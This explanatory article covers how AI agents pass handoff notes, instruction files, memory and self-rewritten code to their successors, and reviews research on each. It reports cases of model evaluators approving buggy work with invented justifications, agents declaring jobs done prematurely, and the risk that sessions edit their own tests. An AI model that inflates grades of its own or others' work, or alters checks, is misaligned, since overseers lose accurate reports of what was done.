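# Designing self-modifying AI agents that write notes or code for their successors

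## What it means for an AI agent to pass something on to its successors

An AI agent is a program that uses a large trained model to carry out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands, and using the results to choose what to do next. Some agents also leave notes, new tools, or rewritten parts of their own program for the copies that run after them. The idea of machines that build better machines goes back at least to the 1960s. Present-day work also addresses a more ordinary problem, which is that agents don't retain what they learned in earlier runs.

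Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move an online shop from one database to another, a job too big for one session. On the first day, the agent converts half of the shop's queries and discovers that one test fails at the end of every month because of an old date-handling bug unrelated to the move. When the session ends, the working context (all the text the model had in front of it) is lost. The next day, a new copy of the agent starts with only the files on the disk. If the first copy left a note about the bug, the new copy can ignore the failing test; otherwise, it will probably investigate the same bug again. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

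The *foundation model* is the large trained model that the agent calls to read, reason or write, and most agents leave it unchanged. The *harness* is the code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. Many papers call this a "scaffold". An *instance* is one running copy of the agent, with its own limited context. A *successor* is any later instance or version that starts from what an earlier one left behind, such as the copy that takes over on the second day.

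Suppose the harness runs the shop's whole test suite after every edit, which takes ten minutes, and the agent rewrites the harness to run only the tests an edit could affect. The original version is A and the rewritten one is B. Going from A to B is one *generation*, a round of changing an agent and passing the result on. Two developers then each let B change itself again, producing C and D. The chain A, B, C is a *lineage*, and A, B, D is another. B, C, D and all their descendants form B's *clade*, a term from biology. If B's rewrite has a flaw that makes it skip a necessary test, B passes that flaw on to the rest of its clade, and the flaw persists in each lineage until a later change happens to repair it.

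### A correction for one task and a change that stays

During the first session, the developer might tell the agent to stay away from the production database. The agent complies while the instruction is in its context, but the instruction is later lost with the rest of that context. If the agent copies the instruction into a file that every later session loads, it changes how its successors behave.

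Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, give this difference a notation. At time $t$ an agent is a pair

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and $\Sigma_t$ for the harness. The harness in turn has four parts: prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as scheduling or safety limits. Separate from the pair is $X_t$, the temporary state of the work in progress, which the agent usually discards when the task is over. On this definition an agent that adapts only $X_t$ has not improved itself, however much better it gets in the course of an afternoon. Self-improvement means a durable change to $\theta$ or $\Sigma$ that comes out of the agent's own activity.

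Real files don't always fit the definition. A note that lists the queries still to convert outlives the session but is worthless once the work is finished, and it may mislead somebody if it is still there a year later. An agent can lose a lesson it should have kept, or turn a correction that was right for one job ("don't touch production") into a standing rule that blocks the next job, which may be a repair of production.

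### Notes, code and weights

An agent can pass things on in three forms, which differ in who reads them, how fast they work, and how easily a person can check them and take them back.

Notes are text that the foundation model reads, and they take effect as soon as a successor loads them. A person can open the file and delete a wrong sentence. However, nothing forces the successor to follow a note, and it may overlook it, misread it or judge that it doesn't apply. A person can also only inspect text that is stored where they can read it. A developer writing at slhck.info (2026) stopped relying on the coding tool's built-in "compaction", which automatically summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary, because it was hard to see afterwards what the summary had kept and dropped. An explicit handoff file does the same job in a form the developer can read.

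The computer executes program code whether or not the model pays attention to it. B's shortened test run, for example, happens after every edit. Code is therefore a more dependable way to pass something on than notes, but it is also more dangerous if it is wrong. People can still inspect it. Programmers have decades of practice in comparing two versions line by line, and ordinary version-control software can restore the old one in seconds. But reading a change is far from enough to know what an agent will do with it, because the behaviour comes from the code and the model together.

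Weights are the hardest to inspect, because a person who looks at them sees billions of numbers. The model computes with them at every step, so a change in them can affect everything the agent does. Changing them takes a training run. Undoing a change means restoring an earlier copy of the whole model, because a bad lesson isn't stored in a single line that someone could delete. Ren and colleagues similarly describe model updates as slow and expensive but stable and general in their effects, and harness updates as faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context.

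For all three, undoing a change does not undo the effects it has already had. Deleting a bad note, for example, stops later instances from reading it but does not remove the work that earlier instances did while they believed it.

### Propose, test, keep

Whichever form the inheritance takes, the systems that improve themselves on purpose run much the same loop. The part of the system that does the changing, the *improver*, proposes a change and makes it in a copy of the agent. The system then tests the copy. If the copy does well enough by some measure, the system keeps it, and if not it throws the copy away. The next round starts from something the system kept. Ren and colleagues compress this into one equation, which in shortened form reads

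$$A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t},\, E).$$

$E$ is whatever the agent's own run produced, such as a record of its actions, a critique or a proposed edit, and $U$ is the rule that commits a change. The first argument of $U$ is the whole history $A_{1:t}$ rather than only the latest version, so $U$ can return to an older version and build on it.

One small example is a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

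The loop works so well there partly because people fixed the goal in advance and a clock can measure it. Most changes to an agent have no such measure, so it is hard to tell whether a reworded instruction is better than the old one or whether a lesson was worth its space in the memory file. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, had the same problem. It stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could alter and try out, so in principle it could run the whole loop itself. But as Ren and colleagues recount, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and weeded out the bad rules by hand, so in practice Lenat did the testing.

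### Why tests replaced proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the full mathematical details of the best-known theoretical design for a self-rewriting program. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful, which is a far stricter test than any benchmark.

The machine has a single life of $T$ time steps. Its initial program $p$ contains an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The quantity it tries to maximize is typically

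$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\!\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the complete state of the machine, including its own program, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ over how the environment might respond. So $u$ is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's lifetime.

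While the problem solver works, the searcher generates candidate rewriting programs, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprogs*, each paired with an attempted proof. The machine runs a switchprog only when the proof shows that running it now gives higher utility than leaving $p$ as it is. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

A machine that leaves its program $p$ as it is keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for any other. This is why Schmidhuber can call the resulting changes globally optimal rather than just local improvements, although the optimality is relative to the axioms and search procedure that the machine began with.

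The design differs from practice in those axioms, which must describe how the hardware behaves, what each operation costs, which events bring reward, what is known about the environment, and the initial program itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges two limits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements that it cannot prove. A machine with limited resources must also ignore improvements whose proofs it cannot find in the time and memory it has.

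For an agent built on a foundation model, proving that a change is an improvement is even harder than these limits suggest. To prove that a shorter prompt leads to better code, one would need axioms that predict what a network with billions of parameters will write in response to the new prompt, and what developers will ask of it next month. Nobody can write such axioms, so no such proof is possible. But anyone can run the changed agent on a few hundred tasks and count the successes. Later systems do this, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which uses benchmark scores in place of the proof required by the original Gödel machine.

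The exchange made self-rewriting agents possible to build, but a test covers only the tasks in it. Anthropic ran into this limit in April 2026, when it gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the work by how much of the gap it closed between a poor baseline and an ideal result. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. But Anthropic also reports that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

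A second loss matters more for successors. The sum in Schmidhuber's formula runs to the end of the machine's life, so it includes a rewrite's effects on every later rewrite. A benchmark score covers only performance during the benchmark. A change that solves two more benchmark tasks but leaves the harness too tangled for any successor to improve further would pass the test. But if it lowered the sum over the machine's life, a Gödel machine with true axioms could never have proved it useful.

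### Models that help to make the next model

This subject matters beyond specialists because AI companies now use their models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next models. A model's work can therefore affect its successors' weights as well as their harnesses and note files, though people are still involved. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on this. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), citing the company's amended stock-market prospectus of November 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

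The second number warrants a lot of caution. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase for the previous quarter, and called even that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Research is further behind than coding, though it is moving quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning roughly that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) puts the share at 1% in March and adds that no part of the work was fully autonomous. Awkwardly, Claude also helped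 produce the estimate. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

METR, an outside organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Readers cannot check the reasoning themselves because Anthropic redacted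 most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

None of this is yet *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. People still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust. The company says in the prospectus that even if it becomes technically possible for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, it does not expect to be able to let Claude do so safely.

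### The designer's two questions

Anyone who builds an agent that passes on notes or code has to decide whether a good change is one that helps the current instance or one that helps the lineage as a whole. This is true of a note file for a database job and of a program that rewrites itself a hundred times. The two goals can easily conflict. If an instance spends ten minutes writing up the month-end bug, it loses that time for its own work but saves its successor an hour. A tangled rewrite of the code helps the current instance but slows down later ones, and it will look like an improvement if the designer measures only current performance.

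Inherited notes and code can become outdated, so passing on more does not always help a successor. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case from its own engineering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers built context resets into the harness. Anthropic uses this fix as an example of how assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own can stop being true when a better model arrives. The people who wrote the fix were still around to question it. After fifty generations of notes and code that agents wrote for other agents, there may be nobody who remembers why a given line is there, and a successor has little to go on in deciding whether it can safely remove the line.

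## Writing notes that let the next session continue the work

When an agent stops halfway through a job, its successor needs to know what is finished, what still fails and what to do next. A *handoff note* is a file that one session writes so that the next can continue the work. Half a page is enough for the shop's database move, but a job that runs over dozens of sessions needs more structure. In November 2025, Anthropic described a harness that provides this structure for building whole web applications.

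### A list of features that all start as failing

Even a strong model such as Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a production-quality app when run in a loop on a request like "build a clone of claude.ai". Anthropic describes two ways such runs went wrong. First, the agent tended to attempt the entire app at once and ran out of context with a feature half built and undocumented. The agent in the next session then had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Second, later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot already worked and declare the job done.

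The harness therefore gives the first session its own prompt. That session sets up the project and leaves behind a setup script called `init.sh`, a list of features, a progress log called `claude-progress.txt`, and a first commit (a saved snapshot) in the version-control program Git. For the claude.ai clone, the feature list had more than 200 entries. Each entry describes something the app should do, gives the steps for checking it, and ends with a field named `passes`, which the first session sets to false. The steps for the "New Chat" button, for instance, include clicking it and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

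Every later session follows one routine, which Prabaker and Wilson set out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a talk by two Anthropic employees:

1. Find the working directory and read the progress log.
2. Run the setup script and a quick test, so that work starts from an app that runs.
3. Pick exactly one feature that still fails.
4. Build it, and try it out in a real browser.
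5. If it works, commit the code, mark the feature as passing and update the log.
6. If features remain, stop and let a new session begin with an empty context.

Limiting each session to one feature limits how much it can leave half built, and a list with 140 failing entries is hard to mistake for a finished app. But the list only works if sessions don't change the tests. A session may change the `passes` field but may not delete or edit a test's description, according to Seven Mental's Chinese-language summary of the post. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file, though Prabaker and Wilson point out that the format cannot prevent them from doing so.

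### Summarizing in place or starting afresh

The November harness cleared the context between sessions. The alternative is compaction, which summarizes the earlier context so the same session can continue. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) compares the two. Compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean start. A reset does, but it uses more tokens, adds delay and makes the harness more complex. It also leaves the successor dependent on what the handoff note contains.

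Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the context resets because, with compaction alone, it still tended to wrap up long tasks too early, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so the engineers dropped the resets and ran the whole build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In a later post, Anthropic calls the resets "dead weight" on that model. Prabaker dated the change to Opus 4.6 in the talk, but it is Opus 4.5 in both written posts. A designer would do better to test a model for the behaviour than to rely on its name.

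Long sessions still need notes. Prabaker and Wilson warn that compaction produces lossy summaries and that these can drift, much as lessons in a shared memory can degrade when they are repeatedly rewritten. Unless the harness keeps the original, the lost details can't be recovered, and nobody can know in advance which ones the agent will need. To avoid this loss, Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores the complete log of a session outside the context, so an agent can go back and read, for example, the few events that led up to a particular failure.

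### A separate agent to judge the work

In the November harness, the agent that built a feature also decided whether it passed. This is a weakness because agents that grade their own work tend to praise it even when a human can see it is mediocre. The design Anthropic published in March 2026 divides the job among three agents.

A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids detailed technical decisions because an early mistake in one would spread to everything built on it. A generator then writes the app one feature at a time. An evaluator opens the running app in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it on several criteria. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets a detailed report and has to try again. Before coding starts on each feature, the generator and evaluator exchange files until they agree on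 what "done" means. For the level editor of a game-making program, that agreement had 27 criteria.

The evaluator is also a language model, and it starts out almost as lenient as the generator. In early runs it found real bugs, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Separating it from the generator helps because engineers can adjust it independently. They read its logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from theirs, and rewrote its prompt, which proved far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. The evaluator also benefits from not sharing the generator's context. Prabaker's team tried showing it the generator's full record but preferred a short structured handoff, because the generator's reasoning can pass on its mistaken confidence.

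The published evidence for the design is mostly demonstration. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to the full harness. The single agent's program looked right, but the game's characters did not respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game, but its six-hour run cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's. Each was run only once, and the comparison does not separate the evaluator's contribution from the planner's.

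With Opus 4.6, the engineers no longer had to divide the work into single features, and they could run the evaluator only after the build. The evaluator still caught a music program's record button that switched on and off without recording anything. But it had become unnecessary on tasks the model already handled reliably alone.

### What a successor saves

KC and Budathoki (2026) ran a controlled test of handoff notes in *Handoff Debt*. They had an agent start 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software, and interrupted it at fixed points, such as after its first edit or first test result. At each of the 181 interruptions, they froze the files and had a successor take over under four conditions. The successor received either the files alone or the files plus one of three accounts of the earlier work, which were the *raw episode* (the unedited record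 of what the first agent did and what happened), a free-form summary, and a structured note with fixed fields. The first agent always ran on the open model Qwen, and the successors ran on three different models.

| What the successor received | Qwen: solved / median events | Gemma: solved / median events | Devstral: solved / median events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% / 99 | 42.5% / 49 | 34.3% / 175 |
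| Files and raw episode | 52.5% / 41 | 49.2% / 21 | 49.2% / 73 |
| Files and free summary | 51.4% / 53 | 44.2% / 33 | 43.6% / 123 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8% / 55 | 43.6% / 39 | 44.8% / 125 |

Notes cut the number of events (each an agent action or a tool result) by 20 to 46%, but had a smaller effect on the share of tasks solved. Only Devstral, the weakest of the three models without help, clearly solved more tasks. The gains for Qwen and Gemma from either kind of note could be due to chance.

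The raw episode did best on both measures for every successor. But it made the first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 with a note, and the episode keeps growing as the work continues. The study leaves out the compute used to write the notes. Its models have only 24 to 31 billion parameters, so the savings may differ for the strongest models.

Successors that had only the files had to do the most work when the first agent had already run a test, seen it fail and edited the code in response. The files show the edit but not the failure that prompted it.

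### A bad note and its repair

At the end of its first day on the shop's database, an agent might write this (an invented example):

```
Migration mostly done. One flaky test, ignore it. Continue with the rest.
```

The successor can't tell which queries remain or which test to ignore. "Flaky" is also wrong, since programmers use it for a test that fails at random, and this one fails at every month's end for a known reason. A better note would be:

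```
State: 60 of 120 queries converted, ticked off in queries.csv.
  Last good commit: 4f2a9c.
Next step: convert the queries in refunds.py, then run
  pytest tests/refunds.
Evidence: full test suite on that commit, 30 April:
  411 pass, 1 fails (test_month_end).
Cause of the failure: report_dates.py mishandles the last day
  of a month. The test also fails on the code from before
  the move, so the move did not break it.
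Tried and dropped: converting refunds and invoices together.
  The totals came out wrong.
Not sure: whether the nightly export still reads the old tables.
  Check before deleting them.
Source of "stay away from production": the developer, 30 April,
  for this job only.
Stops being true: once someone fixes report_dates.py, take
  test_month_end seriously again. Delete this note when the
  move is finished.
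```

The harness can fill in part of the note without the model. In the structured notes of KC and Budathoki, the harness copied the changed files, the last test command and its result from the logs, and the model wrote only the parts that needed judgement, such as the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action. Notes failed when they kept the general story but lost an exact command or warning. They also failed when a successor trusted its predecessor's interpretation and pursued an approach that didn't work. The instructions for every takeover therefore told the successor to treat the note as history and to check important claims against the files. Fixed fields don't guarantee a good note. In one task, the structured note left the test results unclear, and the agent that read it failed, while the agent that read a free-form summary succeeded.

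A person can test a note before relying on it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests opening a clean session, giving it only the note, and asking it to name the completed work, the open issues and the next check. If the person has to fill in any gaps, the note is incomplete.

Most of the note about the database should be deleted when the job is finished. UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of course slides, recommends keeping only a lesson that should change future work, and writing it as a trigger, an action and a consequence. In the course's example, Git on Windows printed a folder path that Python could not find. One session spent forty minutes on the bug, and two days later a new session wrote the same faulty line. The lasting note gives the trigger (computing the project's root folder), the action to take, and the consequence of not taking it (the command fails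 for every Windows student). A separate history file explains why the obvious fix doesn't work, and agents search it only when they need the reason.

### When a note pays for itself

That separation matters because a note that every session loads has a running cost. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a note costs $W = 2{,}000$ tokens to write (a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word) and $L = 150$ tokens to load in each session. In a share $p = 0.1$ of sessions it saves $S = 4{,}000$ tokens of repeated investigation. The average net gain per session, and the number of sessions until the note has paid for itself, are

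$$g = pS - L = 400 - 150 = 250, \qquad n = \frac{W}{g} = \frac{2{,}000}{250} = 8.$$

The note breaks even after eight sessions only on average, and there is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that none of the first eight needs it. If it helped in fewer than 3.75% of sessions, loading it would use more tokens than it saved, so it would never break even. If the agent could tell when it needed the note and loaded it only then, the average gain would rise to 385 tokens per session and the note would break even by the sixth session. A system that rewards a session only for its own result gives that session no reason to use 2,000 tokens writing the note.

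After twenty sessions, the note has saved a net 3,000 tokens. Someone then fixes the problem it describes but forgets to delete the note. If later sessions ignore the note, reading it still uses 150 tokens each time, which cancels the saving after another twenty sessions. If it leads one session in ten into a 4,000-token detour, the average loss is 550 tokens per session, and the saving is gone by the sixth. The note may do more harm by misleading the agent than by wasting tokens. Once someone has fixed the shop's date bug, a failure of the month-end test means that something new is broken, and the outdated note would lead the agent to ignore it.

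### Instruction files that every session loads

Many software projects now keep a permanent file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects. Controlled studies have found little evidence that these files help agents solve more tasks.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 established benchmark tasks and on 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Compared with having no file, model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and by 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly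 better than the generated ones. The generated files increased costs by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents acted on what the files said. When a file mentioned the Python tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code, which cost more money without solving more tasks. Overviews of the project's structure were especially unhelpful, because agents took about as many steps to reach the relevant code with an overview as without one.

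*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no context file, a file in every prompt, and a set of pages they could look up. In that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, and OpenAI's Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The study used at most 17 tasks and would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time, so it adds only weak support. Its analysis of near misses is more informative, because it found that the agents had failed at the programming itself, which no fact in an instruction file would have fixed.

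Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, did find that agents finished sooner and wrote less output with such a file. Khatri suggests that the studies disagree because one used Codex and the other Claude, and different tasks are informative for different agents, but that doesn't fit well, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested both. The studies more likely disagree because the files differ in what they contain. One project's file in Khatri's study included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the warning and 2.44 times with it. The comparison rests on four tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, but it matches the result of the handoff experiment. An agent can work out a project's structure by looking at it, but without a note it learns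 that a test suite is slow, or that an approach has failed, only by running the suite or trying the approach again.

These studies also measure only whether the code passes tests. A file could get every agent to follow a team's naming rules without changing the score.

Outdated instructions can mislead agents. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check by Treude and Baltes, who found that 23.0% of 356 projects had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, for 24 days, the file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that somebody had already deleted. Other outdated instructions had worse effects. Agents followed an old rule to represent amounts of money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, even though the existing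 code counted in whole cents. One agent rewrote working code to match an outdated file.

The same paper proposes fixing this with a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code wherever it conflicts with the documentation. This would backfire when a team has just adopted a new rule and wants agents to update the old code to match. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a more cautious tool that compares recent code changes with the documents that cover them and warns the agent at the start of a session if only the code has changed.

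UT Austin recommends replacing a note with a test when a machine can check the rule. A test that rejects floating-point prices takes up no space in an agent's context. Like a note, it can go out of date, but then it fails where the developers can see it.

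## Keeping a shared memory useful as it is rewritten

An instruction file usually changes slowly enough for a person to review each edit. Many agents also keep a *memory store*, a lasting collection of records or lessons that many later sessions read. They may add to it after every task without anyone checking. Suppose the shop's developers keep using agents after the database move, for refunds, reports and price changes. After a few hundred sessions, a new instance cannot read everything its predecessors left.

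One option is to keep the raw episodes and show the new instance some of them. They contain the exact commands and error messages, but even one can make a prompt very long, as in the handoff experiment. The alternative is *consolidation*, which means rewriting the episodes into shorter general lessons. Thirty episodes about the shop's reports might be reduced to one sentence: "If a report test fails at the end of a month, check the date handling first."

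At its best, consolidation makes the old episodes unnecessary. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Without a memory, GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles. With one, it wrote a short Python program early in the series that tries every combination, saved it, and reused it from then on, which raised its score to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but kept doing the arithmetic without code, and its score went from 12% to 14%.

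### One update in Agentic Context Engineering

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a widely tested consolidating method, known as ACE. Its memory is a "playbook", a list of short entries that the agent has in its context while it works. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how often it helped or misled. In the shop's playbook, an entry might look like this (an invented example):

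```
[tests-014]  helpful: 6  harmful: 1
After an edit that touches only refunds, run tests/refunds first.
The full suite takes ten minutes.
```

One model plays three roles under different prompts, and an update goes as follows:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context, and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, together with any feedback such as a test result or the correct answer, and draws lessons from it. It can revise them over several rounds.
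3. The Curator turns the lessons into a small set of proposed entries, called a delta.
4. Ordinary program code merges the delta into the playbook. It appends new entries and updates existing ones where they stand, for example by raising a counter.
5. A clean-up step compares the entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits the context.

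In step 4, no model rewrites the whole playbook, because a full rewrite can erase most of the memory in a single update. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this happen to a Dynamic Cheatsheet memory on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model had cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no memory.

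On AppWorld's normal test tasks, the agent averaged 53.3% without memory, 70.3% with ACE, and 56.9% with a version of ACE that lacked incremental updates. Most of the benefit therefore depended on making small updates that leave old entries alone.

ACE also depends on reliable feedback. On a task of labelling items in financial documents, an agent that learned as it went, without seeing correct answers, scored 67.3%, compared with 70.7% with no memory. Occasional bad lessons did less harm. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1% when the researchers had the Reflector write a deliberately harmful lesson at every fifth step.

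Unlike ACE, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps one document that the model itself rewrites for each new problem. The model judges without an answer key whether its solution was right. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines drawn from successful runs. It replaces specific details with placeholders, so an order for dry cat food becomes steps for finding any product.

### What hundreds of updates do to good lessons

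Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether consolidated lessons stay useful as the updates go on. They built memories from the same recorded runs in three ways:

- In the one-pass condition, the model reads all the runs together and writes its lessons once.
- In the grouped condition, it does this separately for each type of task, and the researchers join the results.
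- In the streaming condition, the runs arrive in batches and the model updates its memory after each batch, as an agent in daily use would.

On ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower when their memory was built from streamed batches of runs than when it was built in one pass over the same runs. Grouping runs by task type worked better than mixing the types, both in one pass and within streamed batches.

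Streaming often helped at first. On WebShop, a simulated online store, agents completed 20% of purchases correctly without memory and 64% with an Agent Workflow Memory built from 8 runs. With a memory built from 128 runs, they again completed only 20% correctly.

Flawed runs could have caused such a decline, so the researchers removed that possibility. They took 19 puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory, and it now built its memory from correct solutions to those same puzzles. With one-pass consolidation it still solved nearly all of them. After ten rounds of streamed updates it solved 52.6%, or 10 of the 19. (The paper's abstract has the model failing on 54% of the puzzles, but the body gives 54% as its remaining accuracy.)

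Some of the fall from 100% is probably due to how they chose the puzzles, because a model may solve a puzzle once by luck. In a broader test, they ran the experiment ten times on the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Its mean accuracy on these without memory was 58.5%. If it had reliably solved the original 19, that mean would have been at least 79%. Ten repeats on the 19 puzzles also gave a smaller gap between one-pass consolidation (70.0%) and streaming (55.8%) than the first test did.

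The decline on the 33 puzzles is still large. Mean accuracy went from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one epoch (one pass through the puzzles) and 38.5% after ten. Although the mean fell only slightly in the first epoch, 11 of the 33 puzzles then went unsolved in all ten runs, so the model must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory had made two thirds of the puzzles easier and the rest close to impossible. Bad luck can't explain the 11 unsolved puzzles, since a puzzle that the model solves half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of going unsolved in ten runs.

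The researchers then let stronger agents manage their own memory. Each model ran in OpenCode, a general coding harness, at its highest reasoning setting, and was free to inspect, revise and delete whatever it had stored. The scores are percentages of 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
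| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The peak is the best of several checkpoints, so some decline after it was likely anyway. Comparing the last column with the first is fairer. After 400 steps, only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher with its memory, GLM 5.2 was back at its starting score, and the other two scored lower. Each puzzle counts for two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

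Long prompts did not cause the loss in accuracy. When the researchers padded prompts with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than 4 points. An automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt included instructions to treat the model's lessons as tentative hints and to trust the examples first.

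### Which part of an update does the damage

A streamed update can lose information when the model first summarizes a batch, when older lessons influence how it reads the new batch, or when it edits the older lessons themselves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues separated these three causes by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and do as it learned from 400 examples, one at a time, and then tested it on unseen puzzles.

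| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Adds and rewrites lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes, but never rewrites | 64.0% |
| Only adds, without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0% |
| Keeps raw episodes, writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but these figures don't clearly support that. Stopping the rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. The advantage of hiding them did not hold up in batches of eight, and hiding them is impractical because a model that can't see its old lessons keeps writing them again. The result on deletion is more useful: a memory that allowed whole entries to be deleted but not edited did much better than one that could only grow.

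Simple arithmetic suggests why the number of updates matters. Suppose, as an illustration, that a detail survives each update with probability 0.99. If the model updates after every one of 400 examples, the chance that a detail from the first example is still there at the end is

$$0.99^{400} \approx 0.02.$$

In batches of 32, the same examples take only 13 updates, and the chance is $0.99^{13} \approx 0.88$. The measured effect is in the same direction but much smaller. With compulsory consolidation, accuracy after 400 examples was 43.2% in batches of one and 59.0% in batches of 32.

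### Three ways for a lesson to go wrong

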